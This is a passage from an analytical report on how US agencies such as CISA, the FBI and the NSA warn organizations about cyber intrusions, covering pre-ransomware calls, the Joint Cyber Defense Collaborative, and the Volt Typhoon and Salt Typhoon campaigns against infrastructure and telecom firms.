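An agency may also stay quiet to protect an operation. According to EPIC's *FBI Victim Notification Procedures 'Unreliable' and 'Incomplete'* (2019), FBI procedures that the privacy group obtained through a lawsuit made clear that the FBI should notify victims "even when it may interfere with another investigation". The inspector general described the rule more weakly, as a duty to *consider* notifying the victim in such cases. Under that version, an agent could think about calling Halden, decide that watching the hackers was more important, and still comply.

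Even a mediocre notification has a big advantage over the bulletins that InfraGard and the Domestic Security Alliance Council send their members, because the security manager doesn't have to work out whether it applies to the company. But the hackers are usually inside the company's network by the time it arrives. Membership in either group can still speed up delivery, because an agent who already knows the security manager can phone instead of visiting.

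### Calling before the files are locked

Through its Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative, CISA tries to call victims after a ransomware gang breaks into their network but before it does the worst damage. These gangs spread through the network, then encrypt the victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. They may take anywhere from a few hours to a few days between breaking in and encrypting the files, according to HIPAA Journal.

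Most of the tips come from outside the government. Security researchers, threat intelligence companies and firms that run internet infrastructure see signs that a gang has entered a network and tell CISA, which finds and warns the victim. Cybersecurity Dive reported that intelligence agencies also contribute. Unlike the NSA's large partners, the researchers don't receive intelligence in return. David Stern, who ran the program, said they wanted to help and trusted CISA to respect their limits on sharing. CISA also told them what resulted from their tips, without naming the victims (DeGrazia, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*).

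Stern said CISA could notify a victim in under an hour and usually did so on the day it received the tip. Gangs can gain control of a whole network eight or nine minutes after breaking in. Even a one-hour warning may come too late to prevent that, but it can still leave time to disconnect machines and shut out the intruders before they lock anything. Some victims lose this time because they think the call is a scam. Stern advised organizations to get to know their regional CISA adviser, keep their website domain's contact details up to date, and post a security contact on the site.

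The program grew quickly. CISA had warned more than 60 organizations by late March 2023 (CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023)). It sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. The total had reached 4,300 by August 2025, which implies about 1,000 in the first seven months of that year, a somewhat slower pace than in 2024. The total includes warnings that CISA passed to more than 60 foreign governments about organizations in their countries.

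CISA estimates that the warnings have saved victims more than $9 billion in disruption, incident response and litigation, or about $2.1 million per warning. That average is plausible for a hospital that would otherwise have had to turn away patients but high for a small school. The estimate also depends on how many of the warnings prevented an attack. If only one in ten did, each prevented attack would have had to cost about $21 million for the total to be right. CISA doesn't appear to have published that share, though it must know something about it from the feedback it collects. Elsewhere, CISA has put the savings at "hundreds of millions to billions of dollars", which better reflects the uncertainty.

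The counts are still better evidence than a tally of indicators or members, because each warning went to a particular organization that seemed to be under attack. The program's method works less well against spies. A ransomware gang has to do something conspicuous, such as locking files, to get paid, so the warning has a clear deadline. A foreign intelligence service that wants Halden's designs can copy them on the first night and stay for a year without locking any files.

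### A program that depended on one person

Stern was the only CISA employee sending these warnings, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Stern sent about 40 a week in 2024. In the fall of 2025, DHS ordered Stern to take a job in Boston with the Federal Emergency Management Agency or leave. Stern fought the order for months and resigned on December 19.

CISA said the program "has not stopped", and one person familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was preparing several staff members to take over, which would make it less fragile than it was under one person. But others said that researchers had trusted Stern personally and that their relationships wouldn't transfer to a successor. Some of the private groups that supplied tips were reconsidering how they wanted to work with CISA. These sources were anonymous, and some may have been Stern's friends or allies, but their worry is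 reasonable because the researchers are volunteers and can stop at any time.

CISA as a whole was also shrinking. In the year to February 2026, it lost at least a third of its staff (Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026)). The White House's fiscal 2027 budget request would eliminate another 867 positions and leave 2,865 employees, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The request would also reduce the number of regional security advisers, whom Stern had urged organizations to get to know before an attack.

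In October 2026, CISA published a strategic plan that promised deeper partnerships and a more proactive defense, though it was still recovering from the cuts (Geller 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). CISA doesn't appear to have published a count of pre-ransomware warnings since Stern left. A monthly count would quickly show whether the researchers are still sending tips.

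## What has joint planning between CISA and technology companies produced?

CISA's calls to ransomware victims came out of a larger project, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), in which the agency and technology companies plan defenses and share information about attacks. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, launched it at a security conference in August 2021 (Friedman, 2021, *CISA’s new ‘collaborative’ group draws praise from Solarium Commission members*). Its first members included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and AT&T, according to PubKGroup's *CISA Launches New Public-Private Defense Collaborative*. By June 2024, the collaborative had more than 300 member organizations.

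### Members, chat channels and plans

The JCDC uses powers that Congress granted in the 2021 defense authorization act, which called for a joint cyber planning office. CISA's *JCDC FAQs* lists three main jobs: writing defense plans, exchanging information during attacks, and publishing guidance. The NSA, the FBI and US Cyber Command also take part. Their participation matters because CISA isn't an intelligence agency and collects little secret information itself.

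Much of the daily contact takes place on Slack. Some channels permanently connect companies in one industry, while others last only for a particular incident. CISA can open smaller channels for sensitive work. It expects companies to send people who analyze threats or respond to break-ins, and it directs policy questions to other bodies. Members label what they share to show how far others may pass it on.

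CISA chooses the most important plans once a year. Its three broad themes for 2024 were government-backed hackers, better basic security, and risks from new technology. Most projects involve 20 organizations or fewer, which makes it easier for competitors to speak frankly. It also means a company can belong to the JCDC without taking part in most of its work.

### The Log4j flaw

The first big test came four months after the launch, with a serious flaw in Log4j. Log4j is free software that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of other products. An attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the volunteers who maintain Log4j. It became public on December 9, and the volunteers released a fix the next day. Within five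 days, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

CISA opened Slack channels for JCDC members and other large technology companies. Members sent CISA 17 threat analyses days before publishing them. They also sent material they never published, which CISA used in its own guidance. On December 13, CISA launched a public list of products that contained Log4j. The list was useful because nobody, including the volunteers who wrote Log4j, knew everywhere it was used.

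There is much less evidence that companies learned anything secret from the government. Many of the people the Board interviewed said social media, especially Twitter, was among the first places they heard about the flaw. The Board also examined classified information and found no confirmed use of the flaw before December 9, apart from two days of activity in early December that looked like testing, so US intelligence agencies probably had no advance warning to give. One member told the Board the Slack channels helped information flow both ways, especially early on, but neither CISA nor the Board appears to have published a count of what CISA sent back.

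CISA's main contribution was to collect in one place what many companies knew. This could still meet the test of telling a company something new, since each software maker knew only about its own products. By July 2022, attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had feared, and the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that involved it. The thousands of engineers who worked through the weekend to install fixes deserve some of the credit, and the JCDC may too.

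### Warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In February 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, CISA began a public campaign called "Shields Up". The agency urged every American organization to prepare for Russian cyberattacks, though it said it knew of no specific, credible threat to the United States. The JCDC gave companies and agencies a place to coordinate their preparations.

According to Nextgov's *Industry reps like CISA's public-private cybersecurity collaborative* (2023), Heather Hogsett, who represented large banks, said the JCDC had been helpful in responding to the invasion. CISA's outside advisers later said the JCDC had delivered "substantial value" during the conflict. But there doesn't appear to be a public account of a company stopping a Russian attack because of something it learned through the JCDC.

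A general warning can still get a company to test its backups or keep more staff on duty over a weekend. But security teams could already read about the risk of Russian attacks in the news, and "Shields Up" gave them no particular server to block. Russian hacking didn't cause major damage to American infrastructure, so it's hard to tell whether the preparations worked or were never tested.

Hogsett also complained that the JCDC spent its time responding to events and hadn't met the need for longer-term planning, although planning was the job Congress had given CISA. In June 2022, business groups had similarly urged the JCDC to grow and to anticipate threats, according to Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Groups Push US to Boost Collaboration on Hacks* (2022).

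### A playbook for AI incidents

The JCDC's work on AI was closer to what Hogsett wanted. In January 2025, CISA published the JCDC's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily report attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. It includes a checklist of useful details and describes what CISA will do with a report. Preparation for the playbook included exercises in which officials and companies practiced responding to an imaginary incident. In *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*, Easterly (2024) listed one of these exercises, planned for late September 2024, as a chance to test how well the JCDC coordinated its members.

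The playbook could save an AI company several hours during an attack, because its staff would already know whom to contact and what to send. But it doesn't supply intelligence about who might attack, and no company appears to have publicly reported using it in a real incident.

CISA's role in AI security has also become less certain. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was absent from a White House AI task force in October 2026. An AI company that follows the playbook may therefore report an attack to one part of the government while another part makes the important decisions.

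### When the first warning comes from outside CISA

The JCDC is designed for companies to warn the government as well as receive warnings from it. The SolarWinds case, which predates the JCDC, is a good argument for this design. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in software updates SolarWinds sent between late March and early June 2020. According to GAO, nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update. SolarWinds estimated that the hackers went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them, and a White House official counted nine federal agencies among the victims.

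No one discovered the intrusions until November 2020, when the security company FireEye found the hackers in its own systems. FireEye alerted the NSA. It also alerted SolarWinds, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. On December 13, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or shut down the affected software. The hackers had been inside government networks for months by then, so a channel that only carried warnings from agencies to companies would not have helped.

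Agencies involved companies more closely in their response to the next big incident, in March 2021, when Chinese hackers were attacking Microsoft Exchange email servers. About 10 companies joined the government's coordination group as formal partners. An official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told GAO that the companies helped identify obstacles and determine the full extent of the attacks. Agencies also told GAO that coordinating with companies had made their response more efficient. This is the agencies' own assessment, but they could compare the response with a recent one in which companies were less involved.

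In 2023, the State Department gave Microsoft the first warning of a breach in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Chinese hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that people use to open their email, and they downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. On June 16, State's security team saw several alerts from a rule it had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes, and it contacted Microsoft that day, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024).

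Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or infected someone's computer, and it took 10 days to discover the forged passes. It found victims at 21 other organizations and blocked the hackers' method by the end of June. State and Microsoft needed each other's information, since State could see that something was wrong with its own email but only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims.

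State found the hackers without a foreign intercept, but it needed a detailed log of who had opened each mailbox. At the time, Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium service, and few, if any, of the other victims had bought it. The Board recommended that cloud companies include such logs at no extra charge, which would allow more customers to spot an attack and raise the alarm. Small customers might still struggle without analysts like State's, who had three years' experience of watching for unusual access.

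State contacted Microsoft, CISA and the FBI, and the FBI shared what it knew about the hackers' methods and targets. The Board doesn't credit the JCDC in its account of the discovery. Direct contact between the people who had the evidence and the company that could fix the problem was enough to start the response. A larger group is more useful afterward, when many other organizations need to check their own systems.

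### Complaints from members

In February 2024, five outside security experts who took part in the JCDC said that they and many colleagues had stopped contributing or had cut back sharply. One of them, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, said the JCDC had "been dead for a while now" (from POLITICO's *Washington recruited private hackers for help. Far-right pressure is pushing them away*). An analyst at another firm said that CISA once took months to pass on a tip about an imminent ransomware attack, by which time the hackers had struck. POLITICO couldn't confirm the story because the analyst wouldn't name the victim or give dates. Such a delay is also very different from the same-day calls David Stern described, although the tip may have gone to other staff.

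The critics said the JCDC had too many lawyers and policy specialists, who were good at managing relationships with large companies but couldn't analyze a tip on Slack. A former CISA official said that only about a dozen of the JCDC's roughly 200 staff were technical specialists. Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, replied that technical experts from elsewhere in the agency regularly helped, and that partnerships often had to begin with a company's senior managers.

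Politics drove some experts away too. Conservatives accused CISA of censorship over its earlier work on election disinformation, and some researchers who had worked with the agency received death threats. One company reduced a planned deal to give CISA ransomware data because the agency hadn't publicly defended those researchers. Goldstein said CISA had seen no significant fall in participation in the JCDC. But a company can remain a member while its best analysts stop posting, so the membership total may not reflect this.

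Some companies felt excluded from the JCDC, according to Inside Cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Building Regional Cyber Coalitions* called the entry requirements vague and said they seemed to favor established companies. CISA says it welcomes infrastructure companies and anyone with relevant "expertise and visibility", but a small security firm can't tell from that whether it would qualify.

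CISA's advisory committee looked into the complaints and recommended in June 2024 that the JCDC spend less time on policy, publish clear membership rules within 60 days, and build a directory of what each member could do. At the same meeting, Easterly said the government needed to "add value in every interaction" and that this had "not always been the case", according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*.

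CISA accepted all three recommendations that October. Easterly reported that the JCDC had opened new channels for urgent incidents and begun sending members a monthly summary of its work. But the directory was incomplete, and the JCDC was still studying its membership rules, which it gave itself another 60 days to finish.

No inspector general or GAO audit of the JCDC itself appears to be public. The closest is a January 2024 inspector general's report on CISA's work with water utilities. It found "inconsistent collaboration" and attributed this to a lack of formal arrangements, according to Government Executive's *CISA needs better collaboration with the EPA and water sector, watchdog says* (2024). This finding supports the advisers' call for clearer rules, but it doesn't show how well the JCDC handles tips.

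### Lost contractors and acting directors

The JCDC had few federal employees and relied on contractors to write memos, arrange meetings and keep in touch with more than 100 agencies. Its contract with the technology firm ICF expired on July 25, 2025, because the Department of Homeland Security hadn't renewed it in time. The number of ICF contractors fell from more than 100 to 10, anonymous sources told Cybersecurity Dive. CISA could keep those 10 only through two-week extensions, until the end of September. The agency said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its work but wouldn't describe them.

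The cuts went well beyond the JCDC. About 40 percent of positions in key areas were vacant, according to a November 2025 memo from CISA's acting director reported by the Daily Herald. Utility Dive reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, repeatedly declined at a House hearing to say how the losses were affecting the agency's work. CyberScoop found that contracts for working with industry had been at risk, though sometimes only temporarily. Security Management's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* quotes CyberScoop's finding that people from across the political spectrum described CISA as "significantly diminished" even at core tasks such as coordinating with companies.

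In October 2026, CISA was still recovering from the cuts, according to Geller. Nick Andersen, at least the third acting director since Easterly left, sent senior staff a memo on November 2 with goals for the new fiscal year. The goals include disrupting major cyber threats and learning how a failure in one kind of infrastructure could affect others, according to *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026). CISA doesn't appear to have said how many people now work on the JCDC, or whether anyone has replaced the ICF contractors.

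Some companies have begun planning on their own. In May 2026, they announced the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose main goal is to change how the country prepares for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). Companies can decide among themselves who will do what when an attack begins, but they will still need agencies to tell them what foreign hackers are planning.

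## How were infrastructure firms warned about Volt Typhoon?

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese government hackers who broke into American power, water, transport and communications networks and then did very little. US officials took this inactivity as a sign that the group was preparing for sabotage. In a February 2024 advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, CISA, NSA and the FBI said they believed the group wanted to be able to disrupt essential services during a crisis or war.

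The hackers rarely stole business or government secrets. *How Chinese hackers graduated from clumsy corporate thieves to military weapons*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by To Vima, describes how they returned to a regional airport's network every six months to check that they could still get in. At a Los Angeles utility, they looked for emergency plans. Many early targets were in Guam or on the West Coast, so senior officials concluded that Beijing wanted to slow the US military if China invaded Taiwan. George Barnes, then the NSA's deputy director, wondered whether Beijing wanted Americans to find the hackers and be scared into staying out of a war. China denies hacking American infrastructure.

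### Why the intruders were hard to find

The hackers usually entered through a flaw in a firewall or other equipment that faces the internet. They looked for an administrator's password and used it to reach the domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network. They used standard Windows commands to copy its database of scrambled passwords, which they took to crack elsewhere. With the cracked passwords, they could log in as employees. They connected through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices, so their traffic didn't appear to come from China.

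Volt Typhoon lives off the land, the practice that makes automated threat feeds weak. Microsoft (2023) published 19 file fingerprints with its first report on the group, all for modified versions of one program that the hackers used only "in rare cases". A company could search for all 19, find nothing and still have Volt Typhoon on its network.

Microsoft also published searches for suspicious commands, including a command that can copy the password database. These searches are more useful, but an administrator setting up a new server can trigger them too. The hackers studied how their victims worked. According to the agencies, in some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, so an alert for logins at 2 a.m. wouldn't have caught them. They also deleted selected logs. By early 2024, investigators had found signs that the group had been inside some networks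 for at least five years.

### Who knew, and when

| Date | Event | Who received the warning |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | The Port of Houston stops an intrusion | The Coast Guard, from the port |
| 2022 | Federal agents begin visiting the Guam Power Authority | The utility, with few details |
| May 24, 2023 | Microsoft and government agencies publish their first reports | The public, and affected Microsoft customers |
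| Fall 2023 | The White House holds a secret briefing | Telecom and technology executives |
| November 2023 | The FBI calls the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts | One of about 200 victims |
| Around the turn of 2024 | The FBI disables malware on hundreds of routers | The public, on January 31 |
| February 2024 | The agencies publish the sabotage advisory | The public |

The first warning came from the Port of Houston, where hackers broke into a server that let employees reset their passwords and downloaded the staff's encrypted passwords before the port disconnected the server. The port's cybersecurity chief called the Coast Guard. The FBI found that the hackers had used a previously unknown flaw in the password software. Microsoft's analysts discovered the same group using the flaw against other companies, and also found the group inside a communications provider in Guam.

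Federal agents visited more than a dozen victims in 2022 and 2023, some of whom did not know they had been hacked. At the Guam Power Authority, agents asked Melvyn Kwek, who ran its cybersecurity, to examine the network, then asked to examine it themselves (Bloomberg Law, *The US’s Worst Fears of Chinese Hacking Are on Display in Guam*, 2025). Such an examination could mean searching months of traffic for tiny anomalies. The utility heard from the government months before the public did, but the agents' first request gave Kwek almost nothing specific to search for.

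The public warning came 21 months after the Houston attack. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, because investigators first had to work out that break-ins at a port, a water utility and a telecom provider were connected. Microsoft said it went public partly because it could see only some of the group's activity and wanted others to investigate. It also directly notified the affected customers it could identify.

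Officials' warnings became much more serious over the next nine months. In May 2023, Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the hackers were developing ways to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. That fall, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, told the executives at the White House that Chinese hackers could shut down dozens of ports, power grids and other targets at will. He wanted their help finding the intruders. In February 2024, the agencies said in the public advisory that they had high confidence the hackers were preparing for disruption.

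The router operation needed a judge's approval, which Foley & Lardner's *U.S. Federal Bureau of Investigation Shuts Down Chinese Hackers Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* dates to December 2023 and the Journal to January 2024. The FBI then sent the routers a command that disabled the hackers' malware. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates, and their owners didn't know hackers were using them. The operation helped victims without requiring them to read or act on a warning. But it didn't remove intruders who already had working passwords, and the hackers could hijack other routers.

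### What companies found and what intelligence added

Companies found much of the evidence that is now public. The NSA says it identified the hackers "together with key industry partners" and credits several private firms with helping it understand them. The NSA's most important contribution may have been to explain the motive. Its analysts had noticed Beijing laying the groundwork for cyberattacks in support of an invasion of Taiwan, which helped investigators understand why hackers were breaking into places with no secrets worth stealing.

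Kristina Walter, then head of the Collaboration Center, gave an example of this cooperation in The Cipher Brief's *Cyber threat to US critical infrastructure dangers in weakest links*. In 2022, the center and its partners uncovered one of the Citrix attacks on defense contractors while identifying the hijacked devices that Chinese hackers hide behind. Walter also said that information shared between agencies and companies helped small municipalities recognize and report activity that looked like Volt Typhoon.

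Jami Wise, an NSA official who works on China, gave a more specific example at a 2024 conference covered by The Washington Times (2024). The NSA knew that hackers were targeting a product made by one of the center's partners. It obtained one of the devices for its experts to examine, while four companies worked with the agency to reduce the threat. The NSA seems to have learned of the threat through intelligence before any company discovered it. The newspaper's account doesn't name the product or identify the hackers as Volt Typhoon, and says only that the center helped stop foreign hackers from burrowing into infrastructure.

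The clearest case of a government briefing leading a company to Volt Typhoon comes from the Treasury Department. Shannon Corless, who led its intelligence office, told the same Cipher Brief panel that officials had briefed staff with security clearances at financial companies about the group. One company then searched its network, found signs of the group and began dealing with them. The company is unnamed. Corless didn't say how long the hackers had been there, so the warning, though useful, may have come late.

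### The call to Littleton

On Friday, November 17, 2023, an FBI agent phoned Nick Lawler, general manager of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, and said the utility was one of about 200 organizations that hackers had broken into. The agent asked for Lawler's personal email address to send him a link. "It sounded like one of those Microsoft scams," Lawler told Lyons of The Register. The utility serves two Massachusetts towns with a combined population of about 15,000 and owns no power plants or transmission lines, so Lawler hadn't expected it to interest a foreign government.

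Lawler swore at the agent, hung up and called the FBI's Boston office. The same agent answered. Lawler still wouldn't give personal information and told the FBI to come to his office on Monday. Staff from the FBI and CISA arrived that day, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. Officials gave Lawler an unclassified document about Volt Typhoon.

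The utility already happened to be installing sensors from the security company Dragos on the network that runs its equipment, through a program funded by the Energy Department. Dragos sped up the work after the intrusion was discovered, and its analysts confirmed that the hackers had been moving between machines close to the control systems. Lawler said that the threat "became real for us" after he saw the activity logs.

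The hackers had entered through a firewall with a known flaw. Its maker, Fortinet, had released a patch in December 2022, but the outside company that managed the utility's security still hadn't installed it by August 2023. According to TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks*, the break-in began in February 2023, so the group's dwell time, meaning how long it stayed before anyone found it, was about nine months. The 300 days reported in SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* probably include some time after the FBI called.

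Dragos found that the hackers had taken no sensitive customer data. SecurityWeek reports that they stole information about control systems, but CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing* reports that they never gained control of the equipment. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of a trade article, attributes this to the separation between the utility's office and control networks. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Lawler's statement that an administrator's password opened the entire network, or with Dragos's finding that office and control traffic ran on the same network. The hackers' patience and the FBI's call may have protected the utility more than its network design did.

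Federal officials then asked Lawler to leave the flaw open so they could watch the intruders. Lawler was uneasy but agreed because other utilities were also victims. The officials installed their own sensors, and the hackers stayed for about another month. The February advisory describes a break-in through an unpatched firewall of the same model, so what officials learned in Littleton may have helped them warn others. The utility took a real risk, though it knew about the intrusion and could have refused.

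The hackers were out of the network a week before Christmas. The utility patched the firewall, rebuilt its network from scratch with free help from CISA, and fired the company that had missed the patch. In August 2024, government testers spent three weeks probing the new defenses and found that they worked.

### How useful were the warnings?

The FBI's call was far more useful to Littleton than the May 2023 advisory, which by then had been public for almost six months. The call led the utility to examine its network, and the officials who followed up had the skills to help. But the hackers had already been inside for most of the year. The FBI may not have known about Littleton any sooner. By the end of 2023 the bureau had traced hundreds of the hijacked routers, and its list of victims may have come from that work, though it doesn't seem to have explained the timing.

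The call was poorly designed because the agent asked for a personal email address and sent a link, as a scammer would. The agent could instead have asked Lawler to call back through the Boston office's public number, then told him which firewall to check. Lawler later said the utility would have reacted faster if it had already known the local FBI staff.

The public advisories were specific. They included the hackers' commands and instructions for detecting them, which a company with good analysts could use the same day. A small utility may not have the analysts or the records. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity* (2024), a fact sheet for infrastructure executives, advises those whose IT teams lack the relevant logs to ask what resources they need. That advice is sensible for a large power company, but Littleton depended on a contractor that had failed to install a patch for at least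 eight months. Dragos also lists an "overwhelming volume of security advisories" among the utility's problems, which another bulletin would have made worse.

The earliest useful warning came with Fortinet's patch and required no intelligence. If the contractor had installed the patch promptly, it would have closed the hole about two months before the hackers used it. Once the hackers were inside, patching alone was not enough because they could log in with stolen passwords. A utility in that position needs someone to check every account and change the compromised passwords, so a warning without technical help may accomplish little.

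Reaching so many organizations is also difficult. Most of the 16 infrastructure sectors consist of many separate operators, according to Axios' *China's attacks on U.S. infrastructure aren't going anywhere* (2024). Agents can visit 200 victims but can't check every town's water department. Public advisories can reach some of the rest. The Record reported that after the 2024 advisory, infrastructure owners contacted the agencies to confirm that they had found Volt Typhoon and to ask for help. This is good evidence that the advisory led to action, although Walter gave no number and only organizations able to search their networks could have responded this way.

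Littleton's experience may not be typical. No other utility would speak to CBS News about being hacked by China, so the public can't compare it with those of the other victims. Some may have heard sooner, believed the FBI immediately, or received a call but not the same help.

### Are the hackers still there?

In March 2024, the NSA's Rob Joyce said that investigators were "still finding victims" and that the government had used AI to discover some of the break-ins, according to The Record's *US is still chasing down pieces of Chinese hacking operation*. In July 2025, Walter said that the hackers had wanted to stay hidden in American networks for years, but "they really failed". Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that publicity had forced the hackers to abandon old methods and develop new ones.

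Later events have supported Leatherman's claim more than Walter's. In April 2026, CISA and agencies from several allied countries warned that Volt Typhoon and other Chinese groups were still hiding behind hijacked devices (Bloomberg Law, *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices*, 2026). In August, federal authorities disrupted a years-long Chinese operation that had used such devices against power companies and the Energy Department (Jones, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, 2026).

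In October, researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the telecom company Lumen, described a network called Silent Train. Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that Volt Typhoon had used it to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the operation had lasted three years and had also affected utilities and Energy Department facilities. Silent Train may have been the network disrupted in August, since the targets overlap.

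If the operation lasted that long, the group was already finding new ways in when Walter said the hackers had failed. He may have been right that investigators had removed many of the older footholds, including Littleton's. Silent Train also switches rapidly between hijacked devices, so a list of their addresses would go out of date even faster than usual. A utility without its own monitoring would have little chance of spotting the intruders unless someone called to warn it.

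## How were telecom companies warned about Salt Typhoon?

While Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage, another group of Chinese government hackers, Salt Typhoon, was breaking into phone and internet companies to spy on their customers. Some of the largest carriers first heard of Salt Typhoon from The Wall Street Journal, according to CyberScoop's *‘Whatever we did was not enough’*, which draws on seven sources, several of them anonymous. Telecom companies should have been easy to warn, since AT&T and Verizon had both used classified indicators to protect customers through the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program, and AT&T was one of the first members of the JCDC.

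### What the hackers took

On November 13, 2024, the FBI and CISA (2024) announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, which show who called whom and when. They had also accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. During the 2024 presidential campaign, their targets included Donald Trump, JD Vance and people associated with Kamala Harris.

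The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires American carriers to be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it. In Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025), the FBI's Brett Leatherman says the Salt Typhoon hackers reached these wiretap systems at some carriers. Some of the systems handle national security cases as well as criminal ones, so a list of tapped numbers could show Beijing which of its spies the FBI had identified.

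The hackers also collected data on people of no obvious interest to a spy. Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said in February 2026 that they had stolen information from "well over a million Americans" and that China would presumably keep it permanently. Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026) quotes him as saying the FBI doesn't know exactly what China plans to do with it.

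### When it began and who noticed

Officials have repeatedly moved the start of the campaign to an earlier date. In December 2024, a senior official thought it had begun at least a year or two before, according to Fortune (2024). *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025), a joint advisory published in August 2025 by agencies from 13 countries, dates the activity to at least 2021. *‘Salt Typhoon’ hacking campaign spreads across the globe* (Nusca, 2025) gives 2019, as the FBI now does. These dates don't necessarily conflict, because the advisory covers activity that only partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon's, and a campaign that began abroad in 2019 may have reached American carriers later.

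Accounts also differ on who noticed the hackers first. In January 2025, Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said her agency had seen them on federal networks before anyone knew they were Salt Typhoon, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Salt Typhoon breach was first detected on federal networks, CISA head says* (2025). The discovery helped the government seize a server the hackers were renting and connect the intrusions more quickly, according to CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*. The New York Times, as summarized by GeekWire, instead credited Microsoft researchers, who spotted unusual activity in 2024 and set off a secret investigation that summer.

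Both accounts could be right. Easterly said that CISA's evidence was useful when combined with tips from industry, and some of those tips may have come from Microsoft. But CISA doesn't appear to have published when it made its sighting, so outsiders can't tell how long the government had this evidence before it warned the carriers.

### Who told the carriers?

Microsoft began warning carriers in the summer of 2024, according to the Times story cited in Nextgov/FCW's *White House convened telecom leaders as details of Chinese espionage hack unfold* (2024). If so, some carriers knew about the hack before the Journal reported it. The companies that complained to CyberScoop may not have been warned, or the warnings may have reached a few security staff who didn't tell their executives.

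CyberScoop dates the Journal's first article to September 2024, while Nextgov/FCW dates it to early October, probably because they mean different articles. According to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Breached Eight US Telecom Providers, White House Says* (2024), the October article reported that the hackers had breached AT&T and Verizon and had potentially accessed the wiretap systems.

By late September, the government was notifying victims every day. The FBI led this work, and CISA called some companies it already dealt with. In their first public statement, on October 25, the FBI and CISA said they had "immediately notified affected companies" after the FBI identified specific malicious activity. That statement and the carriers' complaint can both be true only if the FBI had no firm evidence about those carriers until around the time the Journal published. A CISA official told CyberScoop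 that the agency had apologized to companies that learned of the hacks from the newspaper, but said that some published details were wrong and that the government has to check its evidence before telling a company that it is a victim.

Officials could have issued a more general warning without first proving which companies the hackers had entered. They could have told security staff at every large carrier that Chinese hackers were in the industry's routers, and listed the commands to look for. A leak might have led the hackers to hide, but the government could have limited that risk by telling only a few people with security clearances at each carrier.

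Detailed public advice followed on December 3, 2024, when CISA, NSA and the FBI published *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*. The guide advises carriers to watch for unexplained changes to their routers and turn off features they don't need. The advice is sensible, but it includes few signs specific to Salt Typhoon that an engineer could search for.

The multinational advisory of August 27, 2025, is much more specific. For example, it says the hackers added their own addresses to a router's list of permitted connections and often named the list "access-list 20". An engineer could check for that in minutes. The advisory appeared almost a year after the first news reports, but the big American carriers may already have known much of its content, because CISA had been privately sending companies advice on how to find the hackers. The advisory was probably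 more useful to small and foreign companies that hadn't received this help.

### How many companies?

In early December 2024, Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, gave the first official count of hacked carriers, which was at least eight (Axios, *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says*, 2024). She added another carrier later that month (Fortune, 2024). In interviews on the day of the August 2025 advisory, Leatherman said the hackers had breached at least 200 US companies (Whittaker, *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon hacked at least 200 US companies*, 2025) and targeted more than 80 countries (Defense One, *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says*, 2025).

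| Measure | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
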